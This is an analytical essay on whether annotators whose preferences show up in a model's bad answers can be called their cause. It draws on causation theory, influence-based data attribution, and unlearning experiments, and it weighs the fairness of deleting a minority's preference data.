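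But eleven choices are enough only if the base model sometimes gives B, the developer counts each choice equally, and β is not much lower than 1. Each of these conditions is also a necessary element of the set, so the NESS test counts them as causes along with the twenty.

Halpern objects that the test doesn't define "sufficient". In an example he takes from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem sufficient for death, yet the poison didn't kill her. Wright replies that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern doesn't see how this helps, because Pamela ends up dead whether or not she is alive at that point, so the first two events are just as sufficient without the extra condition.

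Something similar can happen when a developer trains a model on two batches of comparisons in turn, either of which would be enough to teach it to give B. By the time the second batch arrives, the model already predicts the choices in it, so the gradients are close to zero and the model hardly changes. The first batch produced the result, as David did. But without it the second would have taught the model the same thing, so neither batch counts as a cause under the but-for test.

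Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles such cases. It starts from a causal model, which is a list of variables and equations for how each depends on the others. An event $X = x$ is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. Both the event and the outcome happened.
2. There is some way of fixing other variables so that the outcome disappears if $X$ changes, but remains if $X$ keeps its actual value. It must also remain if any variables on the path from $X$ to the outcome are put back to their actual values.
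3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

If the arsonist had dropped no match, the forest fire would depend on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the match. In the case of the two batches, if the second batch's effect is held at its actual value, nearly zero, the behavior depends on the first batch, which is therefore a cause. The second batch is not a cause. The behavior depends on it only if the first batch is removed, and the last part of the second condition then fails when the second batch's effect is set back to nearly zero.

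This verdict requires a variable for how much each batch changed the model. Halpern compares this to a murder trial where two people fired and the court needs to know which side the bullet entered from. A developer who has only the finished model can't separate the effects of the two batches, and needs checkpoints or logs from the training run to do so.

### How much each annotator contributed

On this definition each of the twenty is a cause of the excess, but so is each voter in a landslide. To tell such cases apart, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduced a degree of responsibility:

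$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. If a candidate wins 6–5, any of the candidate's six voters could have changed the result alone, so $k = 0$ and each has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch first, so $k = 5$ and each voter has responsibility 1/6. Anything that isn't a cause has responsibility 0.

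B's share depends on one of the twenty only if enough of the others chose A to bring it just above the limit. The answer changes with the limit the developer sets.

| Highest share of B the developer accepts | Others who must change first | Responsibility of each of the twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0 | 1 |
| 15% | 4 | 1/5 |
| 10% | 9 | 1/10 |
| 0% | 19 | 1/20 |

Oddly, each annotator becomes less responsible as the developer sets a stricter limit on B. The same twenty choices exceed a stricter limit by more, so more of the others would have to change before any one choice made the difference. The measure also gives very small numbers for causes spread across many contributions. If no set of 60,000 comparisons is enough to remove OLMo 3's sycophancy, each comparison has a degree of responsibility of at most 1 in 60,001.

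The degree of responsibility also depends on what is treated as a single unit. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies the measure to single database records, and one could also apply it to single comparisons. But many annotators supply thousands of comparisons. Halpern imagines two voters who control 8 votes and 3 votes and support the same winner. If each must cast all their votes together, only the larger voter is a cause. If they may split their votes, the smaller voter is also a cause, with responsibility 1/2, because the larger could have split 4–4, which would let the smaller voter decide the result. Whether an occasional annotator counts as a cause may therefore depend on whether the developer treats a busy annotator's work as one block or as thousands of separate choices.

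### Why dissenters look like the cause

People rarely list every cause of an event. They say the spark caused the fire and don't mention the oxygen. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, argue that people pick the factor that breaks a norm. In one of their examples, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not, but both groups usually take them. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has no pen to write down an important message.

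The receptionist would have had a pen if either Professor Smith or the assistant had left one. Yet on a scale from 1 to 7, people's average agreement was 5.2 that Professor Smith caused the problem and 2.8 that the assistant did.

Hitchcock and Knobe tested whether people called the professor the cause only because they wanted to blame the professor. In a survey of 3,422 people, they used a story with a good outcome, in which a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a drug and the patient recovers. People agreed more that the doctor caused the recovery (3.9) than that the pharmacist did (2.5), though both had to sign. In another story, which had no people in it, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch the battery, and only one of them is supposed to. People agreed more that the misplaced wire caused the short circuit (4.9) than that the other wire did (2.7). Philosophers in the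 survey showed the same pattern.

The norms can be statistical, about what usually happens, or prescriptive, about what ought to happen. Hitchcock and Knobe think people blend the two into one sense of what is normal. This could easily mislead someone reading a list of flagged comparisons. The twenty are unusual and tend to head the list, so they look abnormal before anyone checks whether they broke a rule. If the instructions were to choose the answer they thought was better, the twenty followed them as faithfully as the eighty.

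We can call the dissenters *a* cause without presupposing that the majority is the norm. Each of the twenty passes both the NESS test and the basic Halpern-Pearl definition, neither of which mentions norms. But someone who calls them *the* cause, and leaves out the recruiters, the training method and the base model, is relying on a norm.

That norm is whatever the developer put in the target set. It may well match the majority's view, but a developer could also have good reasons to side with the minority. If 80% of annotators shared a factual misconception, for example, it would be reasonable to call their choices the cause of the model's false answers.

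Calling one contributor the cause therefore presupposes a standard for what the model should do. A developer can sometimes defend such a standard without appealing to how many annotators agree with it, as with a rule against helping people do serious harm. But the data may not contain a consistent standard for an annotator to violate. In the comparisons that Goodfire's method ranked lowest, the preferred response was a refusal, and one of the refused requests was for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. An annotator who preferred compliance in a flagged comparison violated Goodfire's norm, but it is less clear that they violated any rule that governed the dataset.

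In a refined version of Halpern's definition of causation, a contingency counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. He admits that this lets the modeler reject almost any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking of what is normal, but he thinks laws, contracts and agreed conventions limit that freedom. An annotator's written instructions could limit it too, but only if they covered the case before the developer saw the output.

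Hitchcock and Knobe argue that calling the abnormal factor the cause is useful because that factor is usually the best one to change. They imagine a journal reviewer who rejects any paper that uses the word "and" more than three times a page. It makes more sense to find another reviewer than to write papers without "and", because the next reviewer almost certainly won't have this rule. The argument works for an annotator with a quirk that hardly anyone shares, but not for a view that a fifth of people hold, since another hundred annotators would probably include about twenty who hold it. The developer would have to delete those annotators' choices from every new dataset.

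Hitchcock and Knobe's other two reasons also depend on the case. One is that it is better to change something bad than to spoil something good, which applies only if B is a bad answer. The other is that restoring a system to its intended design is less likely to cause new problems. This doesn't apply if the developer designed the pool to report what people prefer, because an annotator who sincerely prefers B is then doing what the developer intended.

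In *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, Güver and Kneer (2025) ran five experiments with 2,688 people to test norms that had nothing to do with the harm, such as a rule that people may rollerblade on a footpath unless they are wearing a grey shirt. People judged someone who broke such a silly rule to be more of a cause of the harm. Güver and Kneer conclude that the desire to blame distorts judgments about causes. Their result is hard to square with Hitchcock and Knobe's account, because obeying the silly rule would not have prevented the harm. But the desire to blame can't easily explain the wires, since nobody wants to blame a wire. Both effects may be real. If so, a developer who learns that a flagged annotator also filed timesheets late may be readier to call that person's preferences the problem.

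### The other candidates

An influence search can't identify the recruiter or the author of the instructions as a cause, because it scores only comparisons. Halpern makes the general point with lung cancer. If a causal model has no variable for smoking, nobody can use it to conclude that smoking was the cause. In the example with the hundred annotators, we can calculate what would have happened if other people had decided differently. The table shows the results of changing one thing at a time.

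| What changes | Users who get B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| The developer deletes the twenty's comparisons | 0% |
| The instructions are different, and ten of the twenty choose A | 10% |
| The recruiter's test screens out fifteen of the twenty | 5.9% |
| Three annotators vote on each question | 10.4% |
| The developer sets β to 0.5 instead of 1 | 5.9% |
| The base model gives B 20% of the time instead of 50% | 5.9% |
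| The developer skips preference training | 50% |

Every change except skipping preference training brings B below 20%. By the but-for test, the instruction writer, the recruiter, whoever chose the merging rule, whoever set β and the base model therefore all helped cause the 20%. Three different changes happen to give the same result, 5.9%.

Skipping preference training would make B more common, because the base model gave it half the time. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, propose measuring the effect of a whole training stage this way, as the model's actual behavior minus its behavior without that stage's updates. They estimate this effect without retraining, and have used the method to find the stage in which image and text classifiers picked up misleading patterns. By this measure, preference training lowered B's share by 30 percentage points. A developer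 who asks which stage produced the B answers would correctly name the base model. To reach an annotator, the developer has to ask instead which comparisons kept those answers from disappearing, and these were the twenty.

The best candidates for the cause of OLMo 3's sycophancy are the pair of models and the training objective. Blank and colleagues found that training on the preferred answers alone, without contrasting them with rejected ones, produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. Six other methods that use the contrast produced at least as large an increase as DPO. Training only on the comparisons that GPT-4.1 had judged, with answers from a larger pool of models, also produced less than half of the increase. Changing these choices, which are not rows in the dataset, had a far larger effect than deleting 60,000 rows.

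The last candidate is whoever judged the output to be wrong. In Liu and colleagues' example, someone decided that leggings are too casual for an interview at a relaxed coffee shop. GPT-5-mini scored the model's answers in Goodfire's experiment, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in Rosser and Lee's. The judge is the reason the answer counts as a problem, but did not cause the model to give it. If that judgment is mistaken, there is no error to trace, and an accurate attribution method will identify the people who were right.

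### Fault and the easiest thing to change

The annotator who preferred the leggings helped to cause the coffee shop answer, but was hardly at fault for it. Chockler and Halpern separate the two with a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should expect to have, given what the agent knows:

$$\text{degree of blame} = \sum_s \Pr(s) \times \text{degree of responsibility in } s$$

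The sum runs over every situation $s$ that the agent considers possible. Halpern's example is a firing squad of ten, in which one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which. The person with the loaded rifle has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. One can also compute blame from what the agent should have known. A doctor who doesn't know about a drug's dangerous side effect may still be to blame if the side effect was well documented.

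The annotator was answering a question about casual pants and had little reason to think the choice would affect advice about interviews, so they bear almost no blame. The developer knew that a reward model applies what it learns from one prompt to others, and could have tested for this effect. What the twenty should have known depends on their instructions. If nobody told them that the developer considered B unacceptable, they could not have expected that choosing it would cause a problem.

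Even this measure leaves out much of what we usually mean by fault. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) notes that it omits how good or bad the outcomes are, what else the agent could have done, and what the agent intended. Annotators typically choose between two responses that someone else supplied, so they may prefer one without approving of it.

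Fault also depends on whose job it was to prevent the problem. Halpern describes a hospital where any of a hundred doctors could have treated a sick patient, but none did. We call only the assigned doctor's failure a cause. An annotator's job is to compare two responses, while the developer's job is to check how the finished model behaves after training on thousands of these comparisons.

Someone can also be the easiest person to act on without being at fault. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar whom Hitchcock and Knobe discuss, proposed treating as the cause whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. The annotator could have avoided the coffee shop answer only by giving worse advice about pants. The developer could have avoided it, though perhaps at considerable cost. Once the model exists, deleting an annotator's comparison may well be the cheapest repair, because the dataset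 lists comparisons individually and they are easy to remove, however well the annotator did the job.

An engineer might reply that a developer doesn't need any of this. If removing certain comparisons fixes the model, it doesn't matter whether they were the cause in the legal sense, and nobody is blaming the annotators.

 

An engineer would be right to say that we can predict what a deletion will do without deciding who is at fault. Hitchcock and Knobe themselves accept that prediction requires only the causal structure, meaning the facts about what would happen under each possible change. Goodfire could measure the 63% reduction without any view on fault. Deleting a comparison also isn't a punishment, since the annotator has been paid and will probably never hear of it.

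But the reply doesn't help a developer choose between repairs that work equally well. Screening annotators more strictly, lowering β and starting from a different base model all reduce B to 5.9% in the example, but they differ in whose views they exclude and what else they change. Effectiveness also doesn't settle whether B should become rarer, since deleting the eighty annotators' comparisons would get rid of A just as effectively.

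The reply also applies only to what the engineer does to the model. Goodfire went further by calling the flagged comparisons mislabelled, since a label is wrong only by some standard. A developer who stops hiring the flagged annotators or lowers their quality ratings treats them as at fault, and needs evidence that they were careless or ignored their instructions. An influence score can't provide that evidence because it is the same whether the annotator made a slip or a sincere choice.

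## What unlearning a group's preferences does to the model

An engineer who removes the flagged comparisons needs to know how this will affect the bad answers and everyone else's answers. Liu and colleagues, who traced the coffee shop answer, give one of the fullest accounts of these effects because they set out to find the cause of a bad answer and then correct it. They report how much their models improved on average, but not whose preferences the models lost.

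### From a bad answer to a changed model

Liu and colleagues studied two tasks: dialogue, which models learned from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, and summarising online posts. The models had between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For each task, the researchers set aside 500 prompts and had the tuned model answer them.

The researchers then had to decide which answers were bad. They scored each answer with an existing reward model and subtracted the score of the answer that the model gave before RLHF. People sorted 50 of the answers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and the researchers chose a threshold that roughly separated the two groups. In the dialogue task, 147 of the 500 answers (29.4%) from the smallest model, opt-1.3B, fell below the threshold. The standard therefore came from whoever sorted those 50 answers and whoever built the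 reward model. If they disliked B, every B answer would count as a fault to trace.

To trace an answer, Liu and colleagues used the features of the reward model they had trained, which are the numbers that its last layer turns into a score. Write $\phi(y)$ for the features of a response, and $d_i$ for the features of the preferred response in comparison $i$ minus those of the rejected one. The score is a weighted sum of the features. So if some mixture of the $d_i$ reproduces the features of the bad answer $\bar y$, the same mixture of reward gaps reproduces its score:

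$$\phi(\bar y) = \sum_i \omega_i\, d_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad r(\bar y) = \sum_i \omega_i\, g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the reward gap in comparison $i$, and the weights $\omega_i$ are nonnegative and sum to one, so the mixture is a convex combination. If two comparisons with gaps of 2 and 1 get equal weight, the answer's score is 1.5. The algorithm ranks the comparisons by how close $d_i$ is to the answer's features, adds them one at a time, nearest first, and stops as soon as some mixture matches those features. If no mixture of the whole dataset matches them exactly, it aims for the closest point a mixture can reach. For opt-1.3B, the algorithm flagged 1,073 comparisons, an average of at least seven per bad answer.

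The mixture shows where a score could have come from, but doesn't establish that it came from there. Adding the same vector to every response's features would leave the reward model's rankings and every $d_i$ unchanged, but could change which comparisons are nearest.

The method can also flag people on both sides. Suppose the dataset contains only our hundred comparisons, and the feature vectors of A and B have the same length. The closest reachable point to answer B then lies halfway between zero and the $d_i$ of a choice of B. The algorithm adds all twenty choices of B but can't reach that point, because their features are identical. It then adds one choice of A and reaches the point with a mixture of three-quarters B and one-quarter A, so it flags all the dissenters and one member of the majority.

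Liu and colleagues next adjusted the trained reward model to make the choices in the flagged comparisons less probable. This technique, called negative gradient or gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. They then used the altered reward model to retune the language model on the prompts it had answered badly, and penalised it for moving away from its old answers on the other prompts.

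The table shows results for models that Liu and colleagues had first tuned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each figure is the share of test prompts on which a judge preferred the model's answer to the pre-RLHF model's answer.

| Model and task | Reward model as judge | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| opt-1.3B, dialogue | 68.3% → 76.4% | 68.0% → 78.5% |
| pythia-2.8B, dialogue | 69.8% → 75.8% | 67.5% → 76.5% |
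| pythia-2.8B, summaries | 65.8% → 76.8% | 70.4% → 79.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries | 63.6% → 75.2% | 68.4% → 72.5% |

The same reward model labelled the bad answers and scored the new ones, so some of the gain in the first column may come from fitting that model's preferences. Scores from GPT-4, a more independent judge, also improved in every case. A second algorithm, ReMax, gave similar results.

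These gains are real, but it's hard to tell how much of them came from unlearning the right comparisons, because the new models also received extra tuning on prompts that the old ones had answered badly. Liu and colleagues compare the new models only with the old ones. A useful control would repeat the extra tuning with the original reward model, and another would unlearn 1,073 random comparisons.

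### What happened on the other prompts

Liu and colleagues also compared the new models directly with the old ones on the 500 prompts. The new opt-1.3B won 76.5% of the time on prompts with bad answers and 73.4% on all 500. They suspect from the lower second figure that the answers to the other prompts got slightly worse. But we can work out the win rate on those prompts, because they make up 70.6% of the total:

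$$\frac{73.4 - 0.294 \times 76.5}{0.706} \approx 72$$

So the judge preferred the new answers on most of the other prompts too, even though the penalty was supposed to keep those answers much as they were. This strengthens the suspicion that extra tuning explains part of the gain.

The same calculation is more worrying for a version that Liu and colleagues trained without the penalty.

| opt-1.3B tuned with PPO | Prompts with bad answers | All 500 prompts | Other prompts (calculated) |
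|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 76.5% | 73.4% | 72% |
| Without the penalty | 88.2% | 43.7% | 25% |

Without the penalty, the new model did better on the prompts with bad answers and lost on about three-quarters of the others. Of the 16 win rates on all 500 prompts (two algorithms, four combinations of model and task, and two judges), 15 fell below 50%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The result shows that correcting one set of answers can easily make others worse, even when the developer unlearns only 2.4% of the comparisons.

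The penalty applied only to the 353 prompts with satisfactory answers, so how well it protects other people's answers depends on how closely their questions resemble those prompts. The improvement on separate test prompts rules out a general collapse, but answers could still have become worse for a small group, because a win rate of 76% is compatible with almost any pattern among the other 24%.

It is impossible to tell from the dataset which annotators' preferences were unlearned. If the busiest annotators each supplied about 4% of it, as the figures for Anthropic's pool suggest, each would account for about 1,800 of the 44,800 comparisons, so all 1,073 flagged comparisons could in principle have come from one person.

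### Deletion, label switching and negative gradient

Suppose a search flags ten of the twenty choices of B. If the developer deletes them and retrains the reward model, 80 choices of A and ten of B remain, and the fitted reward gap rises from 1.386 to $\ln(80/10) = 2.08$. At β = 1, with a reference model that gives the two answers equally often, the model then gives A 89% of the time. Label switching instead turns the ten into choices of A, which leaves 90 choices of A and ten of B. The gap is then $\ln(90/10) = 2.20$, and the model gives A 90% of the time.

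Switching has only a slightly larger effect than deleting here because adding a choice of A changes little when most of the pool already chose A. In an evenly divided pool, switching one label would have about twice the effect of deleting it. Switching also adds ten votes for A that nobody cast, while deletion leaves the data as if the ten had never taken part.

Negative gradient works differently. With each step, the developer moves the gap in the direction that makes the ten flagged choices less probable. If the learning rate is $\alpha$ and we average over the flagged comparisons, one step changes the gap by

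$$\Delta g = \alpha\,\sigma(g)$$

In ordinary training, the steps shrink to zero as the reward model approaches the best fit, but here they grow from $0.8\alpha$ toward $\alpha$ because $\sigma(g)$ increases as the model favors A more strongly. The table uses $\alpha = 0.1$.

| What the developer does | Reward gap | Users who get B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 20% |
| Deletes ten choices of B and retrains | 2.08 | 11% |
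| Switches ten labels and retrains | 2.20 | 10% |
| Negative gradient on the ten, 8 steps | 2.06 | 11% |
| Negative gradient on the ten, 20 steps | 3.2 | 4% |
| Negative gradient on the ten, 50 steps | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| Deletes all twenty and retrains | unlimited | 0% |

Eight steps of negative gradient happen to match deletion almost exactly, but the method has no rule for stopping there. After a deletion, the ten remaining choices of B keep the gap at 2.08. Negative gradient uses only the flagged comparisons, so the people who made those ten choices have no effect on the result. A developer who flags half of a minority can therefore erase the whole minority's view. Methods that also keep training on the other comparisons, or that penalise movement away from the old parameters, would eventually stop, but the stopping point depends on the developer's settings.

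Deleting all twenty removes the stopping point from retraining as well, so the gap of 2.39 that their influence scores predict is far too low. In practice the gap stays finite because developers limit how far training can go, for example by penalising large values. Suppose we add a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}g^2$ to the loss. The best gap then satisfies

$$80\,\big(1-\sigma(g)\big) = \lambda g$$

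With $\lambda = 1$, the gap is 3.18 and 4% of users get B. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the gap is 5.06 and 0.6% of users get B. Once the last dissenter is gone, the engineering setting $\lambda$ determines how certain the model becomes, and no annotator's preference accounts for the difference between these two models.

A real reward model might keep some support for B, because it also learns from comparisons about other questions. But deletion can have a larger effect when β is lower. At β = 0.5, deleting only ten of the twenty reduces B's share from 5.9% to 1.5%.

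### Choosing what to unlearn by its effect

So far the developer has picked the comparisons first and unlearned them afterward. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two steps, and unlearns bad responses rather than comparisons, directly from the language model. Its method, Unlearning to Align (U2A), has an inner problem, which finds the model that results from unlearning each response with a given weight, and an outer problem, which looks for the weights whose resulting model scores highest for following preferences.

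For a single response, they estimate the change in the score $J$ from unlearning it with weight $\omega$ as

$$\Delta J \approx -\frac{\omega}{2}\,\nabla J^{\top}\, \nabla L$$

where $L$ is the loss that unlearning minimises, in this case the log-probability of the response. This is close to an influence score without the Hessian. If the change that makes the response less probable also raises $J$, unlearning it helps.

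Unlearning a group of bad responses often doesn't improve the model. Feng and colleagues drew 150 groups of 32 bad responses from each of three datasets and unlearned each group from a Llama 2 model. The model's score rose for some groups and fell for others. In another experiment, unlearning a few responses produced most of the possible gain, and unlearning many more brought no further benefit or made the model slightly worse. Unlearning a bad response can harm the model, perhaps because the model also learned something useful from it.

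Feng and colleagues compared several methods on SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, using a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The score is the average output of a reward model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Average score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −19.8 | 7.6 |
| Retraining without the bad responses | −17.9 | 10.4 |
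| Negative gradient on all of them | −18.0 | 20.4 |
| Negative gradient with U2A's weights | −7.6 | 17.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that retraining is not the best way to unlearn if the goal is to follow preferences. That seems right, but it also means that U2A isn't really unlearning in the usual sense. The retrained model is, by definition, what the model would have been without the data. A model that scores ten points higher than the retrained one has moved well beyond that, toward whatever the reward model rates highly. This is useful when the unlearned responses help people commit crimes, but more troubling when they express the view of a fifth of the annotators.

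U2A also favors unlearning as few examples as possible, because its weights add up to one and it penalises the sum of their square roots. Suppose twenty identical examples express the view that B is better. The penalty is $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ if the weight is spread equally over them, and 1 if it is all on one example. Since the examples are identical, both choices change the model in the same way, so the method should put all the weight on one. A developer could then truthfully report having unlearned a single example, even though the model had lost the view of all twenty people. The size of a deletion, such as the 2.4% in Liu and colleagues' experiment, is therefore a poor measure of how much of a minority preference survives.

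### When the deletions come from one group

In earlier work on the right to be forgotten, *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when deletion requests come mainly from one group of people. They trained small neural networks to predict, for example, whether someone earns over $50,000 or will reoffend, then deleted half of the data on either a privileged group, such as men in the income data, or an unprivileged one, such as women. Retraining on the remaining data changed the models' fairness only slightly and their accuracy by less than 5%.

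The researchers also tested SISA, which divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A deletion then requires retraining only the models that used the deleted data. When the researchers grouped the data of people most likely to request deletion into the same shards, SISA was the fairest method in nine of ten cases on one measure, the ratio between the two groups' rates of favorable predictions.

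That arrangement could be bad for a minority preference. If the hundred annotators were divided into five shards of twenty and the dissenters shared one, the other four models would outvote theirs on every question. Deleting the dissenters would then not change the output.

Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, got more varied results with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. They deleted people at random, only from the minority, or only from the majority, and measured how far error rates differed between racial groups. On the income data, models became fairer after standard methods unlearned members of the minority. The researchers suggest that the deleted people may have been outliers, and that a model can generalise better without them. Their own method keeps a fairness penalty during unlearning, and its results closely matched those of retraining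 with the same penalty.

They warn of a feedback loop in which deletions make a model worse for a group and more of its members then ask for their data to be deleted. Something similar could happen with preferences. If people who prefer B find that a chatbot never gives it, they may stop using the chatbot, and the developer will hear fewer complaints about A.

The small and mixed effects in these two studies offer little reassurance about the twenty dissenters. In the income data, each person has a recorded income, and members of a group don't all push the model the same way, so deleting some of them can make its predictions for the group better or worse. The twenty dissenters all push the model toward B, so deleting their choices always moves it away from what they want. The case would be closer to the income data if the developer deleted everyone from one country and those people had a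 mix of views.

That last case may be common when a developer deletes by demographic group. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, people within each group often disagreed about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for every group. Deleting all the conservatives' ratings would remove many opposing opinions along with whatever views the conservatives shared.

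Later work has instead used unlearning to make models fairer. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies it to both fairness and robustness, and weights examples differently to avoid over-unlearning, where a model loses more than the developer intended. It also points out that equalising outcomes between groups may harm fairness within a group. A developer who balanced a model's answers between men and women could still have removed the views of men and women who disagreed with most of their own group.

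### What remains of a minority's data

Unlearning can also remove too little. In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether traces of deleted data remain in a model. Researchers usually check this on a random sample of the training data, and such a sample contains few unusual examples. But models tend to memorise unusual examples more strongly, so these may be harder to remove.

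One of the datasets contained emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The Houston area code appears 135,307 times, while the code for Allentown, Pennsylvania, appears once. Wei and colleagues took a random set of emails containing phone numbers and made a copy in which they replaced only the area codes with the rarest one. They trained one model on each version, unlearned the emails, and tested how well an attacker could distinguish them from emails the model had never seen. Since everything else was the same, any difference in the attacker's success had to come from the area code.

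They measured leakage by comparing the attacker's success with what it would be against a retrained model:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

AUC is the chance that the attacker ranks a deleted email as more likely than an unseen one to have been in the training data. After negative gradient unlearning on GPT-2, leakage under one attack was 0.089 for the original emails and 0.140 for those with the rare code. If the attacker does no better than chance against the retrained model, the AUCs are about 0.54 and 0.57. The absolute difference is small, but leakage is 57% higher for the emails with the rare code. Across six unlearning methods, two models and three datasets, Wei and colleagues found at least 20% more leakage for rare data in most cases.

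Negative gradient on Llama 2 was an exception. The method has no natural stopping point, and here it went so far that it left evidence of which emails had been deleted. The leakage for the original emails was −0.56, meaning that they looked far less like training data than emails the model had never been trained on. If the retrained model's AUC is again 0.5, the unlearned model's is 0.22, so an attacker who reversed the ranking would be right 78% of the time. In these tests, Wei and colleagues stopped each method once perplexity had risen by more than one point, or after a fixed amount of computation. In another experiment, on GPT-2, two passes of negative gradient over the data sometimes ruined the model.

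This study uses "minority" to mean any rare value in the data, such as an area code, so the results don't directly concern people with unusual opinions. They could still matter to annotators. A large reward model can't predict a dissenter's choice from the general pattern, so it may memorise the comparison. If the dissenter later asks the company to delete it, the deletion could pass a test on random comparisons even though traces of this one remained. The twenty might then lose their influence on the model's answers while their data stayed recoverable.

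### The experiment that is missing

No one seems to have published an experiment that trained a language model on a mixed annotator pool, removed one group's comparisons, and measured which users were worse off. When they built PRISM, Kirk and colleagues described a similar ideal experiment, which would train models on feedback from different groups, such as a hundred American men, and measure how well each model serves everyone else. That was beyond the scope of their study, so they had groups choose among existing models.

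Ali and colleagues trained each model on one group's ratings, so they never removed a group from a mixed pool. They found no significant effect outside the quality a group had rated. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings rather than men's didn't noticeably change emotional awareness. This hints that removing a group might have a narrow effect. But Liu and colleagues' results without the penalty suggest that unlearning can affect unrelated answers, and only a direct test could show which pattern holds for a group's preferences.

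*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies the related question of how to divide a limited budget for human feedback among different kinds of people, once the developer has stated whose welfare takes priority. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) calculates "participation externalities", the effects of one person's participation on other people's welfare. It calculates them for demographic groups and, in a sample of 100 people, for each pair of individuals. Because deletion reverses participation, the same approach could estimate who gains and who loses from it.

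In our example, we assume that the users are divided 80–20, like the annotators, and that each is satisfied if they get the answer they prefer.

| | Before deleting the twenty | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users who prefer A and get it | 80% | 100% |
| Users who prefer B and get it | 20% | 0% |
| All users who get the answer they prefer | 68% | 80% |

Average satisfaction rises by 12 points, although one user in five will never again get the answer they want. A head-to-head comparison would also favor the new model, because whenever the two models gave different answers, the new one would give A, which 80% of users prefer. The win rates that Liu and colleagues and many others report can't distinguish removing a minority's preference from correcting an error. The missing experiment therefore has to report results separately for the people whose preferences the developer removed.

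PRISM could supply the data, since it includes profiles of the raters. Researchers would train one model on everyone's comparisons, a second without those of a chosen group, and a third with the same number of comparisons removed at random. The third model would help separate the effect of losing the group's views from the effect of having less data. The researchers could then repeat the removal with label switching and negative gradient to see whether the methods differ as much as they do in the arithmetic. They could also train each model several times to measure chance variation.

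The groups should include people who share a preference as well as people who share a trait. The researchers could identify the dissenters by their choices on half of the questions and test the models on the other half. They would then recruit new users, some who share the removed preference and some who don't, and have them compare the models' answers without knowing which model each answer came from.

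The result would depend heavily on the choice of test prompts. Suppose deletion reduces B from 20% to 0%, as in the table. On contested questions, users who prefer B would see a difference one time in five and otherwise choose at random, so they would pick the old model 60% of the time. About 200 votes from these users would usually be enough to detect that preference. If only a tenth of the prompts were contested, as might happen with ordinary chatbot requests, they would pick the old model 51% of the time, and the researchers would need about 20,000 votes. A developer who tested only on everyday prompts could easily conclude that no users were worse off.

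## Which preferences a developer may rightly remove

Even if that experiment showed that deleting the twenty annotators' comparisons left users who prefer B clearly worse off, the developer might still be entitled to delete them. That depends on whether the annotators were there to produce something like an assistant's draft of a letter, which a manager may rewrite, or something like a ballot, which an election official may not alter.

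### Assistants, witnesses or representatives

Annotators can have three roles, which Coyne calls extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, annotators stand in for the developer, so a choice the developer rejects is a wrong guess at what the developer would say, and the developer may delete it freely. InstructGPT is the clearest example, since its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

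If preferences are treated as evidence, annotators know something the developer doesn't, and a developer who ignores them is irrational. That something may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct. On such questions, the developer may remove unreliable annotators, and expertise matters more than numbers. If the twenty annotators are pharmacists and the other eighty are not, the developer should remove the eighty.

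Annotators' answers can also be evidence of what a community thinks, for example about whether a word is offensive. An unusual answer is then part of what the developer set out to measure. Deleting the answers of the twenty annotators who prefer B turns an accurate finding that 20% of people prefer B into a false finding that nobody does. Before removing an answer, the developer needs a reason to think that it doesn't show what the annotator believes, or that the annotator doesn't belong to the community.

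Under authority, annotators' choices count because of who the annotators are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even when it thinks those decisions are mistaken. For Coyne, this requires that the annotators be a random or representative selection of the public, and that the developer has handed the decision over to them, even if only implicitly through how it set up their job. Deleting a choice is then close to annulling a vote, which officials may do because of fraud or an ineligible voter, but not because of which side the vote favored.

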